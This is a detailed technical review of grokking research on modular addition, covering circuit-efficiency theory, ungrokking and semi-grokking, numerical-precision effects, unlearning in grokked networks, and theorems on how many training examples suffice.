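A more efficient circuit does not always replace its rival completely. Varma and colleagues prove a theorem about circuits that produce identical logits on the training data and differ only in norm. The result depends on κ. If κ is 2 or more, the solution with the lowest loss gives all the weight to the most efficient circuit. If κ is less than 2, every circuit keeps some weight, in proportion to

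P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

The simulation sets κ to 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. The table has twice the norm of the rule, so it gets one eighth of the rule's weight.

This happens because a circuit's squared norm grows as w^(2/κ). When κ is 1.2, this is w^(5/3), so each extra unit of logit from the same circuit adds more squared norm than the one before. To produce a total logit of 9, the rule alone needs a squared norm of about 38.9. If the rule supplies 8 and the table 1, the total falls to 32 + 4 = 36, even though the table is the less efficient circuit. When κ is 4, the squared norm grows as the square root of w, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The rule alone then needs 3, whereas the same mixture needs about 6.8.

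As κ approaches 2, small differences in efficiency matter more. If one circuit has 10% more norm than the other, the more efficient circuit gets 1.3 times as much weight when κ is 1.2, but 37 times as much when κ is 1.9.

Near the critical dataset size, the theorem therefore allows a network either to settle on one circuit entirely or to keep a balanced mixture and reach only middling test accuracy, which is semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues say their theory does not predict which will happen. They based κ on the number of layers, because doubling every weight in a simple network with κ layers multiplies its output by 2^κ. If κ were exactly the number of layers, mixtures would be ruled out in any network with two or more layers. But some of their transformers settled at middling accuracy, so the number of layers is probably a poor guide to κ.

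### Measuring efficiency in real networks

Varma and colleagues used their single-circuit networks, which either memorized random labels or relied almost entirely on the Fourier algorithm, to test the central claim about data. They varied the number of training examples, the strength of weight decay and the random seed, and recorded each network's norm and its logit for the correct label. They then sorted the runs into six bands by logit to see how much norm a network needed to produce logits of a given size.

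As predicted, within each band, memorizing networks had larger norms when they had more examples to store, while the norms of generalizing networks did not depend on the number of examples.

Efficiency also varied a lot between seeds. The memorizing networks covered a much wider range of norms than the generalizing ones, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed less norm than the generalizing networks. Across all the generalizing networks, a larger norm did not seem to go with larger logits. The expected relation appeared only among runs with the same seed and number of examples but different weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that different starting weights lead to different versions of the same algorithm, such as ones with different key frequencies, and that some versions are more efficient than others.

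If so, each run has its own critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues call this oversimplified, because the size at which the circuits balance also depends on where training starts. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already generalized fell to about 70% only when their training sets were cut to 800 to 1,000 examples.

The measurements are evidence that the two algorithms' efficiencies change differently with data, but weaker evidence of the critical size at which they are equal. Random labels probably make memorization look less efficient than it is with true answers, which would make the estimated critical size too small. The generalizing networks were all trained on large sets, so it is an extrapolation to assume that their efficiency stays the same near the critical size, where it matters most.

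### Grokking without weight decay

The explanation relies on weight decay to penalize inefficient circuits, but some networks grok without weight decay, including Gromov's and the best-known network from Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that weight decay matters largely because it prevents rounding errors. They found that after memorization, the updates, especially those to the output layer, mostly scaled up all the logits together, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Without weight decay to limit this growth, the correct answer's logit eventually exceeds the others by so much that the computer rounds that answer's probability to exactly 1.

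This happens when the computer adds up the terms in softmax, the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities. The largest logit contributes a term of 1, and the others contribute much smaller terms. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the sum stays at 1 if the smaller terms total less than about 0.00000006. On a 113-hour clock, that requires the right logit to exceed each of the others by about 21. The loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient that should raise the right logit. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

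Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When the networks trained on 40% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more data, they began to generalize but stopped improving when the collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. Test accuracy also stopped improving when the researchers removed the right answer's gradient from a network that was generalizing normally.

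Prieto and colleagues then replaced softmax with StableMax, whose terms grow linearly rather than exponentially with large positive logits. Networks trained on the same 40% of the pairs grokked without weight decay, while their norms increased substantially. The output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, as in Nanda and colleagues' network, although Prieto and colleagues describe their check of this as superficial.

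These findings suggest a second way the amount of data could affect generalization. A smaller training set is easier to memorize, so the collapse comes sooner, and with few enough examples it comes before the network has generalized at all. When a network without weight decay fails to generalize from a small training set, the cause may be limited arithmetic precision rather than the relative efficiency of the circuits.

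Rounding also explains the "slingshots", sudden spikes in training loss that some researchers had proposed as a cause of grokking without weight decay. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) shows that calculating the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removes the spikes. Barron and colleagues removed them in 32-bit arithmetic by rewriting the calculation so that it never adds the small terms to 1. For networks trained with weight decay on a 31-hour clock, average test accuracy was 100% without the spikes and 94% with them, so the spikes did not cause those networks to generalize.

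### Can efficiency matter without weight decay?

Grokking can occur without weight decay, but Varma and colleagues argue that this makes their account incomplete rather than wrong. They suggest that gradient descent itself tends towards efficient circuits, an effect known as implicit regularization, and that weight decay adds to this tendency. That would explain why weaker weight decay delays grokking without always preventing it.

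This has theoretical support from earlier proofs that Prieto and colleagues cite. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies every output by a fixed power of that constant. The proofs show that when such a network keeps training after fitting its data, gradient descent tends to increase the margin (the right logit's lead over the highest wrong one) relative to the weight norm. Producing the largest margin for a given norm is the same problem as producing a given margin with the smallest norm, which is very close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. The norm can keep growing during this process, so a rising norm does not refute the account. Softmax Collapse would interrupt the process by stopping the updates.

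For modular addition, the most efficient solution by this standard seems to be the Fourier algorithm, at least when the network sees the whole table. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan summarize a proof by Morwani and colleagues for wide networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. The proof shows that every neuron uses a single frequency in the solution with the largest margin under a particular norm. It does not show how much of the table is enough, or how long training takes to find the solution.

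Another experiment by Prieto and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, although they interpret it differently. They removed the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without memorizing first. When the steps are small, the modified updates hardly change the weight norm. The network can then lower its loss only by producing better logits with the same norm, so the method in effect trains directly for efficiency.

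Weight decay does affect the timing. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, analyse networks that start with large weights and train with weak weight decay. They prove that the network moves abruptly towards a small-norm solution at a time of about (1/λ) log α, where α now stands for the scale of the starting weights and λ for the strength of weight decay. Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the wait. In their experiments on addition modulo 97, networks without weight decay also generalized perfectly in the end, but gradually.

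However, a small norm does not guarantee generalization. Lyu and colleagues built a different task in which training first finds a solution that generalizes, but a more efficient solution does not. With 32 training examples, test accuracy reached 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, which is chance when there are two possible answers. Efficiency favours the general rule only when that rule fits the particular training set with the smallest norm.

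Singh and colleagues reject the efficiency account more firmly. Their networks grokked while their norms rose, some without weight decay, and they conclude that weight decay mainly reduces rounding errors. But a rising norm is unsurprising because they used StableMax, which encourages very large logits. To give the right answer a probability of 0.999999 on a 113-hour clock, softmax needs a gap of about 18.5 between its logit and the others, whereas StableMax needs a gap of at least 21,000. The networks that grokked without weight decay also had help from a network that had already generalized. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the pairs without this help, those with weight decay grokked within 15,000 steps and those without it did not.

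Weight decay also seems to do more than prevent rounding errors. Barron and colleagues trained networks without it on a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard calculation, test accuracy reached 61% and then fell to 23% after a spike. With their corrected calculation, test accuracy rose to 85%. Networks with both weight decay and the corrected calculation reached 100%, although those runs also used a different value of ε.

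The objection shows that weight decay is not necessary for grokking, but it leaves the idea of efficiency largely intact. The part about data remains untested without weight decay, because Varma and colleagues measured efficiency only in networks trained with it. If gradient descent favours efficient circuits by itself, a network that has generalized without weight decay should also return to memorization when its training set becomes small enough. The change should happen at a similar dataset size, but probably take much longer.

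## What happens near the critical size and when examples are taken away?

If storing answers is more efficient than computing the rule when there are few examples, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when trained further on only a few of its original examples. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect from their theory before observing it, and called it ungrokking. They also looked for semi-grokking, the intermediate test accuracy that their theorem allows near the critical dataset size. Both effects appeared in their experiments on addition modulo 113, but at different dataset sizes, so the critical size cannot depend on the number of examples alone.

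### Removing examples after a network has generalized

To test ungrokking, Varma and colleagues first trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 pairs. This produces a network that relies on the Fourier algorithm, though it is not strictly grokking because no pairs remain for testing. They then continued training on a small subset and tested the network on the pairs they had removed.

The rule still fits the smaller training set, and the network already answers every remaining pair correctly. The only change is that memorizing the remaining pairs in a table now incurs a smaller weight-decay penalty. In the invented example from the previous section, cutting the training set to 500 examples makes the table's penalty half the rule's, so weight decay favours a return to the table, and the network stops answering the removed pairs correctly.

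One set of runs covered seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs (3.1% to 11.7% of the table), each about 25% larger than the last, with ten seeds per size. Every run began with perfect test accuracy. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy became poor while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With 800 to 1,000 pairs (6.3–7.8%), some runs settled at about 70% test accuracy. A lookup table that treats (a,b) and (b,a) as one entry would get only 6–8% of the removed pairs right at these sizes, so these networks must have kept a working part of the rule.

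As the subset shrinks, test accuracy drops steeply from high to near zero, but the balance between the circuits shifts gradually. Varma and colleagues compared how much each circuit contributed to the correct logit. Among networks with similar parameter norms, the ratio of the generalizing contribution to the memorizing one rose steadily over six orders of magnitude as the subset grew. Accuracy changes more abruptly because an answer counts as correct as soon as its logit is the highest, even by a small margin.

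The known error in their method of separating the circuits is far too small to explain a millionfold change. For a pure lookup table, increasing the number of pairs from 390 to 1,494 would raise the measured ratio only about fourfold.

They also repeated the experiment with different strengths of weight decay, and the curves of final accuracy against subset size overlapped almost perfectly. The theory predicts this, although overlapping curves can't rule out a shift of a few percent.

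The results on nine other tasks, which involved modular arithmetic or operations on permutations, were less uniform. Test accuracy fell below 100% in many cases, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the size at which it fell did not depend on weight decay. Some of the exceptions to these two findings may come from the time limit, because the runs lasted a fixed 100,000 steps and a network with weak weight decay changes slowly. A task with a rule that a network can implement very efficiently might also have a critical size below the smallest subset tested.

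### How ungrokking differs from ordinary forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Singh and colleagues describe a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 and was then trained on addition modulo 107. It quickly generalized on the new task, but its accuracy on the old one dropped immediately. The new examples have different answers, and learning them overwrites weights the network used for the old task.

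Varma and colleagues regard ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting about which their theory makes three more precise predictions:

1. Removing examples is enough. The network does not need any new ones.
2. Whether the network forgets depends on how many examples remain, with a sharp change around the critical size.
3. The strength of weight decay does not affect how much the network has forgotten by the end of training.

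The results of the main experiment on modular addition matched all three predictions. The second is probably the most informative, because a network that forgot whatever it was no longer trained on would lose the removed pairs at every subset size, whereas these networks retained them when the subset was large enough. The third is more surprising, because weight decay drives the whole process in this theory, so one might expect stronger weight decay to cause more forgetting.

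Ungrokking is also hard to explain if the only obstacle to generalizing is finding the right algorithm, because these networks had already learned it and then lost it while it still fit every training example.

No other group appears to have repeated the sweep over subset sizes, so the evidence for ungrokking comes mainly from the laboratory that predicted it. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the word "ungrokking" in modular addition, but for a network that trains from scratch on too few examples and never generalizes. Its example, a small transformer trained on 2,600 pairs, doesn't test the prediction because the network had no generalization to lose.

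### Generalizing only partly

Semi-grokking is difficult to observe because training near the critical size is extremely slow, the point at which the two circuits are balanced varies from seed to seed, and accuracy rises quickly from low to high as the balance shifts. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. These sizes were somewhat above their estimate of the critical size, so they hoped that a few seeds would produce an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit or an unusually efficient memorizing one, making the two evenly matched.

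At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended at middling test accuracy. One finished at 83%, after its accuracy had spiked several times and while its training loss was still fluctuating within a fixed range. Neither the spikes nor the fluctuation has been explained yet. Many other runs semi-grokked only temporarily, and some of these rose through several plateaus before generalizing perfectly.

Varma and colleagues describe one of these temporary cases in detail, a run they picked by hand with 1,532 pairs, or 12% of the table:

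- Around epoch 8 million, test accuracy rose to about 55%. By then the network had trained 200 times as long as Nanda and colleagues' networks did in total.
- It stayed there for ten million epochs.
- Around epoch 18 million, the parameter norm dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%.
- Around epoch 32 million, the test loss began to rise again, for unknown reasons.

They suspect that the network first found a rather inefficient version of the general algorithm, which could only match the lookup table, and later a better version that displaced it. The sudden drop in the norm fits this, since a more efficient circuit needs smaller weights. But they did not examine the network's circuit before and after the drop to see whether it had changed, for example by using other frequencies.

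They also guess that longer training would have brought many of the semi-grokked runs to full generalization and some of the failed runs to partial generalization. If so, middling accuracy is often a stage before generalization, and the six runs are weak evidence that a mixture of the two circuits can be stable. The ungrokking runs that settled at about 70% accuracy are somewhat better evidence, because those networks started with a good version of the general algorithm and still ended with a mixture.

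Huang and colleagues independently found semi-grokking on the same task. They trained one-layer transformers of several widths on 2,000 to 4,000 pairs, with 11 seeds per condition. At a width of 64, half that of the networks Varma and colleagues used, test accuracy was intermediate between 2,000 and 3,000 training pairs (15.7–23.5% of all possible pairs) and nearly perfect at 3,000.

However, most of these results are averages over the 11 seeds. If six networks generalize perfectly and five not at all, the average is about 55%, though no single network is close to that. Huang and colleagues show one run that rose to partial accuracy through several plateaus, so the effect does occur in their networks too, but we can't tell from the averages how common it is.

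Ootani, by contrast, saw little partial generalization in single runs. The theory allows either outcome, but training time may also explain the difference. Ootani trained for at most 1,500 epochs, too few to reveal plateaus like those that Varma and colleagues' networks took millions of epochs to reach.

### Why the starting point matters

The two routes to about 70% accuracy differ more than twofold in the number of examples they take.

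| Starting point | Training pairs | Share of the table | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already generalized | 800–1,000 | 6.3–7.8% | about 70% |
| From scratch | 1,532 | 12.0% | about 55% for ten million epochs, then 100% |
| From scratch | about 2,000 | 15.7% | about 70% |

Varma and colleagues call the idea of a single critical size oversimplified because it implies that both routes lead to the same balance at the same number of examples. They think the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

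In the invented example, suppose that a network trained on the whole table learns a version of the rule with a squared norm of 900, while one trained from scratch on few examples learns a less efficient version that needs 2,000. Memorizing still needs 1 per example, so the critical size is 900 for the first network and 2,000 for the second. With 1,500 examples, the first keeps the rule and the second memorizes, although they train on the same data under the same penalty. If the second network later learns a version that needs only 1,200, it will generalize too.

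The networks trained from scratch may also have been stuck at a poor solution. Varma and colleagues found that the training loss at the end of their ungrokking runs was always lower than in networks trained from random starting weights, so the random starts had evidently not led to the best solution available for those examples. The networks that had already generalized are therefore probably the better guide to the size at which the most efficient memorizing and generalizing circuits balance.

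*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) shows that starting weights can strongly affect how long even a very simple network takes to learn. The network has 170 weights in three layers and no nonlinear operations, and its task contains two patterns. It learned both in about ten epochs when it started from random weights. With the same data and penalty, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the second pattern when it started from weights that had settled under a stronger penalty and captured only one pattern. It took more than 10,000 epochs when it started from weights that captured neither.

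Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. In the simple network, it arises because the loss has to rise before it can fall to the better solution. The network escapes when noise from the random batch of examples used in each training step happens to carry it over this barrier. As this explanation predicts, the logarithm of the waiting time before escape rose linearly as Ersoy and Wiesner lowered the noise.

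The analogy with modular addition is imperfect. Ersoy and Wiesner varied the penalty on the weights rather than the number of examples, and their network is too simple to memorize its training set. Varma and colleagues used every training example at every step, so their networks had no batch noise to push them over a barrier. The plateaus in those networks more likely ended because a better circuit slowly grew strong enough to take over.

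It is hard to say how large the effect of the starting point is. The figure of 2,000 pairs comes from a single run, which might have generalized fully with more training. The run with 1,532 pairs generalized fully after 18 million epochs, which suggests that longer training closes part of the gap between the two routes. But for any practical length of training, the circuit a network uses at roughly 1,000 to 2,000 pairs depends on both the number of examples and what the network learned before.

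### Losing generalization without losing data

Test accuracy can also fall late in training when the training set stays the same. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition for much longer than usual. Its average test accuracy reached 97% and later fell to 68%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They saw a similar fall, to about 50%, in a network trained without weight decay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for up to ten million steps. With weight decay, that network's accuracy declined only slightly.

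Prakash and Martin call this effect anti-grokking. Both networks still generalized considerably, since guessing would give only 10% on the digits and less than 1% on addition, although Prakash and Martin describe the effect as a collapse to chance. They distinguish it from ungrokking because the data never change and, for the digits, no weight decay favours one circuit over another. They link it to a few abnormally large weights that appear late in training.

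A fall in test accuracy after long training therefore does not by itself show that a smaller training set caused it. In the ungrokking experiments, the alternative explanation is unlikely because accuracy depended so closely on how many examples remained. The late rise in test loss in the run with 1,532 pairs is harder to classify. That run used weight decay and its data did not change, so the efficiency theory does not explain the rise. It may be a mild form of the effect that Prakash and Martin describe.

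### Deliberately unlearning examples

Developers sometimes want to remove the influence of particular training examples from a network, for instance because a person has asked for their data to be deleted. Retraining without those examples is the surest way, but it takes a lot of computation, so researchers have devised methods that need less, known as machine unlearning. Liang and Li (2025) asked in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* whether these methods work better once a network has grokked.

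Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took two versions of each network, one saved before the late rise in test accuracy and one saved after it, typically around step 500,000. They then tried to make each version forget 15% or 50% of the images in two of the classes. The table gives the larger network's accuracy before and after they used Fisher forgetting on 15% of the images in those classes. This method adds noise to the weights that matter most for the images to be forgotten.

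| Version of the network | Images to forget | Images to keep | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved before grokking | 86.3% → 83.6% | 79.3% → 77.1% | 73.7% → 71.8% |
| Saved after grokking | 100% → 80.4% | 100% → 99.4% | 80.7% → 80.9% |

After forgetting, the grokked network was about as accurate on the forgotten images as on images it had never seen, and it lost almost no accuracy on the rest. Before grokking, the network lost about the same small amount on all three sets. Liang and Li suggest that this is because different examples affect more separate parts of a grokked network. They compared the weight changes from the images to forget with those from the images to keep. The similarity was 0.999 before grokking and 0.426 after it, where 1 means the same direction.

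The advantage appeared with most methods, but some did a lot of damage. A method called SCRUB reduced a smaller network's accuracy on the images the network was supposed to keep from 100% to 27% when applied after grokking, and from 61% to 23% when applied before.

Liang and Li treat lower accuracy on the forgotten images as better unlearning, which is questionable for a network that generalizes. In another experiment, on photographs of house numbers, they retrained a network without the images it was meant to forget, and it still classified 84% of them correctly. One of their unlearning methods reduced a grokked network's accuracy on such images to 6.4%, so that network had lost much more than the images' influence. Similarly, in modular addition, a network that computes the rule should still give the right answer for a pair after perfectly unlearning that pair.

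The comparison also does not show whether grokking itself is responsible. The version saved before grokking classified only 79% of the retained images correctly, so it had not memorized its training set. The two versions differ in training time, in how well they fit the data, and in how well they generalize.

The evidence from language is weaker still. Liang and Li could not get a language model to grok a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so they compared individual examples. They labelled an example "locally grokked" if its loss hardly changed after epoch 20 of 100. The model forgot these examples more readily than ones it was still learning at that point. But the model had learned the "locally grokked" examples early, whereas grokking means generalizing late.

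These experiments differ from ungrokking in both the method and the amount of data removed. Most unlearning methods act directly against the chosen examples, for instance by changing the weights to raise the loss on them. In ungrokking, ordinary training continues without them. Liang and Li removed 3% or 10% of the training images, while Varma and colleagues removed between 88% and 97% of the pairs across the seven sizes they tested.

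The study's closest equivalent to ungrokking is a baseline that removes some training images and keeps training the network on the rest. After 15% of the images in the two classes were removed, the larger grokked network still classified 90% of the removed images correctly. The theory would not predict ungrokking when so much of the training set remains. But the baseline is a poor test of the theory, because the network's accuracy on the remaining images also fell, from 100% to 88%, which suggests that the extra training disrupted the network in some other way.

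## How few examples could be enough?

A network trained on a small set of examples can fail to generalize for two reasons. Other rules may fit the examples as well as the correct one does, or the examples may determine the rule but training still produces a lookup table. Adding data helps in both cases, so an observed threshold isn't enough to tell which reason applies.

### How examples pin down a rule

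In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) worked out how many examples determine the rule in a simplified network. The task is ordinary addition, with no wraparound, of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. The network learns a position Eᵢ, called an embedding, for each number i. It adds the positions of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Since the order of the inputs doesn't matter, there are p(p + 1)/2 distinct problems.

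Suppose the network fits its training examples and the decoder never gives the same output for two different totals. If the training set contains 0 + 4 and 1 + 3, the decoder must give both the same answer, so their totals must be equal:

E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃

Geometrically, the four positions form a parallelogram. Each such equation restricts where the numbers can be, and enough of them leave only one arrangement, in which the numbers are evenly spaced along a line.

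With the numbers 0 to 5, seven of the 21 problems are enough to force the line. (Liu and colleagues count eight, but their list includes 2 + 4 twice.) Put 0 at position 0 and 1 at position 1. The examples then fix the other four numbers:

- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 have the same answer, so 1 is midway between 0 and 2. That puts 2 at position 2.
- 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 have the same answer, so the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 0 to 1, which is 1.
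- 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 have the same answer, so 3 is midway between 2 and 4. Together with the previous step, this puts 3 at position 3 and 4 at position 4.
- 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 have the same answer, so the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 1 to 2. That puts 5 at position 5.

Even with a perfect line, the network can still give wrong answers. All seven examples add up to 2, 4 or 6, so the decoder has not been trained to produce a 5, and nothing ensures that it gets 2 + 3 right. The only new problem it is sure to solve is 2 + 2. To solve all 21 problems, the network needs at least 15 examples, one for each of the 11 possible sums and four more to supply the equations.

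For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set forces the line. It rose abruptly when the set contained around 40% of the problems, or 22 of 55. When they trained networks, the number of steps needed to form 95% of the possible parallelograms also changed sharply near 40%.

The theory also explains why generalization takes longer near the threshold. Liu and colleagues replace real training with a simpler process, in which the positions move to reduce the mismatch in the equations. Each kind of deviation from the line then shrinks exponentially at its own rate, which depends on the training set, and the slowest rate determines how long generalization takes. With too few examples, at least one deviation has a rate of zero and never disappears. Above the threshold, more examples tend to raise the slowest rate, so generalization comes sooner.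 The trained networks followed this trend, though the predicted numbers of steps were only roughly right.

These experiments made the problem easier than usual, because each position was a single number and the addition was built into the network. The equations also need changing before they apply to a clock. On the seven-hour clock, 0 + 2 equals 1 + 1, 1 + 3 equals 2 + 2, and so on round to 6 + 1, which equals 0 + 0. The steps between neighbouring hours would therefore all have to be equal, and seven of them would have to lead back to the start. With ordinary positions, this is possible only if every step is zero.

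The argument works if each number is an angle, as in the Fourier algorithm. Seven equal steps can then add up to any whole number of turns, so each step must be a whole number of sevenths of a turn. These are the frequencies the algorithm uses. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on a 53-hour clock and found the numbers arranged in a circle when the network generalized perfectly.

### When the examples determine the rule but training misses it

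Trained networks often did worse than their examples allowed. For the numbers 0 to 3, Liu and colleagues trained networks on six of the ten problems, which is enough to force an ideal network to arrange the numbers in a line. Depending on the learning rates and the random seed, their real networks produced either that line or any of the less regular arrangements. The arrangements were better when the decoder was updated more slowly than the numbers' positions, probably because a fast decoder can fit the examples before the numbers have moved into place.

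Another experiment kept the training set at 45 of the 55 problems and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. Some networks generalized immediately, some grokked, some only memorized, and some failed even to fit the training set. So even 82% of the data was not enough for generalization when the learning rate and weight decay were poorly chosen.

Varma and colleagues accept the theory for this simple task and architecture, but object that it does not explain semi-grokking. They don't elaborate, but a rough count supports their objection. In the run they describe in detail, the network trained on 1,532 pairs from the 113-hour clock. After allowing for mirror images and for the first example of each answer, these pairs give about 1,300 equations for only 113 unknown angles. That should have been far more than enough to determine the circle, yet test accuracy stayed near 55% for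 ten million epochs before rising to 100% without any new training data.

The theory allows intermediate accuracy only when the examples determine part of the arrangement but not all of it, so it doesn't explain that plateau or why it ends.

Ungrokking is an even clearer case. The smallest subset in those experiments had 390 pairs, which supply about 275 equations for the 113 angles. Such a subset would typically be missing three or four of the 113 answers, far too few to explain why test accuracy fell almost to zero. The theory of Liu and colleagues therefore gives a minimum amount of data, while the efficiency account addresses which circuit training tends to produce above that minimum.

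In some tasks, by contrast, the training examples don't determine the remaining answers. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies Latin squares, which are tables where every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. The table for modular addition is a Latin square, but most Latin squares have no simple rule behind them. Gu and colleagues prove that no method can reliably predict the missing entries of a large, uniformly random Latin square from a fixed share of its entries.

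The experiments used tables with 97 rows and columns. Networks trained on irregular Latin squares fitted the training entries, but in all 24 runs they got less than 0.14% of the other entries right, compared with about 1% for guessing. They could do worse than chance because each symbol appears only once in each row and column, so repeating one from the same row or column is always wrong.

Gu and colleagues also disguised modular addition by randomly renaming its rows, columns and answers. The disguised tables were as complex as the irregular ones by one standard measure, the number of terms in a polynomial that reproduces the table. Yet all 30 networks trained on the disguised tables memorized and then generalized, with a median test accuracy of 100%. Generalization depends on whether the table has a structure that links its entries, even if the table looks irregular.

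### How much data different learners need

The amount of data needed also depends on how the network learns. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two stages of training in a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. In the first stage, called the kernel regime, the weights move so little that the features (the patterns the neurons respond to) barely change from their random starting state. The network learns only how to combine them. Its answer for a new pair is then a weighted sum over the training pairs, where each pair's contribution depends on a measure of similarity fixed before training.

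That similarity is of little use for modular addition. Random starting weights don't systematically place 5 closer to 6 than to 80, so the network can only detect whether two pairs share a number. Mohamadi and colleagues use this symmetry between the numbers to prove that, for some constant C, a network trained on fewer than Cp² pairs has an expected squared error on all pairs at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. The method would do equally well if all the numbers were renamed, so it would have to learn every renamed version of the table equally well, and a small set of fixed features cannot fit them all.

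A network with fixed features needs a constant share of the table, however large the clock. The theorem does not give the size of that share, so it does not predict a threshold such as 20%. It also concerns squared error rather than accuracy. As Mohamadi and colleagues note, a network can have a large squared error and still give the right answer the highest score, and nobody has yet proved a similar limit for accuracy.

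Once the network starts to change its features, it can manage with less. Mohamadi and colleagues consider networks that fit all n training pairs with a large margin while keeping their largest weight small. They prove that the share of wrong answers is then at most about

√(p^(5/3)/n),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The number of pairs needed therefore grows roughly as p^(5/3), while the table grows as p², so a larger clock needs a smaller share of its table.

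This result requires that the number of hidden neurons be at least 8p and grow no faster than p, and that the margin be within a constant factor of the largest possible one. It also assumes a limit on the largest single weight, rather than on the parameter norm used in the efficiency account. Mohamadi and colleagues chose this limit because other theoretical work shows that AdamW, the usual optimizer in these experiments, implicitly limits the largest weight.

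The theorem does not prove that training finds such a network, so the researchers tested this experimentally with 2p^(5/3) training pairs. On a 113-hour clock, that would be about 5,280 pairs, or 41% of the table. The networks grokked, and so did a one-layer transformer. Their features hardly changed until they had fitted the training set, and then changed a great deal.

Starting from much smaller weights also shortened the delay. Such a network has to grow its weights considerably before it can fit anything, so it begins to learn features before it has memorized the training set. However, it took longer to reach high test accuracy. In this account, the delay in grokking comes from how the network trains rather than from the data, because the same examples that are too few for the early network are enough for the later one.

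Some evidence supports the exponent of 5/3. Gu and colleagues give thresholds of 33%, 25%, 23% and 20% for clocks of 47, 79, 113 and 211 hours. The number of pairs needed therefore rises from about 730 for the smallest clock to 8,900 for the largest, which corresponds to growth as p^1.67. The agreement with 5/3 is partly luck, since neighbouring clocks give exponents between about 1.5 and 1.8.

### Can the requirement be lower still?

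Two papers from 2025 prove that much less data can be enough under other conditions. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) studies the stage in which each hidden neuron learns separately. Each neuron's weights then climb a landscape whose height measures how well the neuron's output matches the answers. If the network trains on the whole table for a clock with an odd number of hours, every peak is a wave with a single frequency. With fewer examples, the landscape changes and may lose these peaks.

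Tian proves that the peaks very probably survive if the training set contains at least about p log p random pairs. This is also roughly how many random examples it takes for every answer to appear at least once. For p = 113, that is about 530 pairs, or 4% of the table, but the theorem leaves out a constant that could make the real number several times larger. For operations where order matters, such as rearranging objects, some features need more data, sometimes much more.

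In Tian's experiments, which averaged over 20 seeds, the training fraction needed for generalization fell as the clock grew, about as fast as this formula predicts. The thresholds from Gu and colleagues fell more slowly, from 33% on the 47-hour clock to 20% on the 211-hour clock. Starting from the same 33%, Tian's formula would give about 10% on the larger clock. The networks and training methods differed, so both results may be right for their own set-ups.

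A generalizing peak can remain in the landscape without any neuron reaching it. Tian trained networks on 3,225 pairs from a 127-hour clock, which is 20% of the table, and changed only the learning rate. At rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the networks learned waves and generalized. At 0.005, the network memorized, so 20% of the pairs was enough for generalization only at the lower rates. Near the threshold, the landscape contains both generalizing and memorizing peaks, and the memorizing ones can be higher. According to Tian, small steps keep a neuron on the slope of a generalizing peak, while large steps can carry it over to a memorizing one.

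A network needs the fewest examples when a sine replaces its usual activation function. Huang and Li (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that any sine network with a small, fixed number of neurons needs only about p examples, up to logarithmic factors, provided it fits them all. Two neurons are enough to solve the whole task, because they can compute the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. The output layer can then compare that angle with the one for each candidate answer.

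No ordinary training method can do much better. Huang and Li prove that any method that treats all the labels alike needs at least about p examples. Such methods include Adam and gradient descent with random starting weights in the last layer. They need this many because they cannot determine which output stands for an answer that never appears in the training set.

For more common activation functions, the bound grows with the number of neurons times p. With 128 neurons and p = 113, that product is 14,464, which is more than the 12,769 pairs in the table, so the bound isn't useful for a typical grokking network.

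| Analysis | Learner | Training pairs needed | Growth when the clock doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Features stay fixed | at least a constant share of p² | 4 times |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Learns features, with a small largest weight | about p^(5/3) is enough | 3.2 times |
| Tian | Neurons learn features separately | about p log p is enough | 2.3 times |
| Huang and Li | A few sine neurons | about p is necessary and enough | 2 times |

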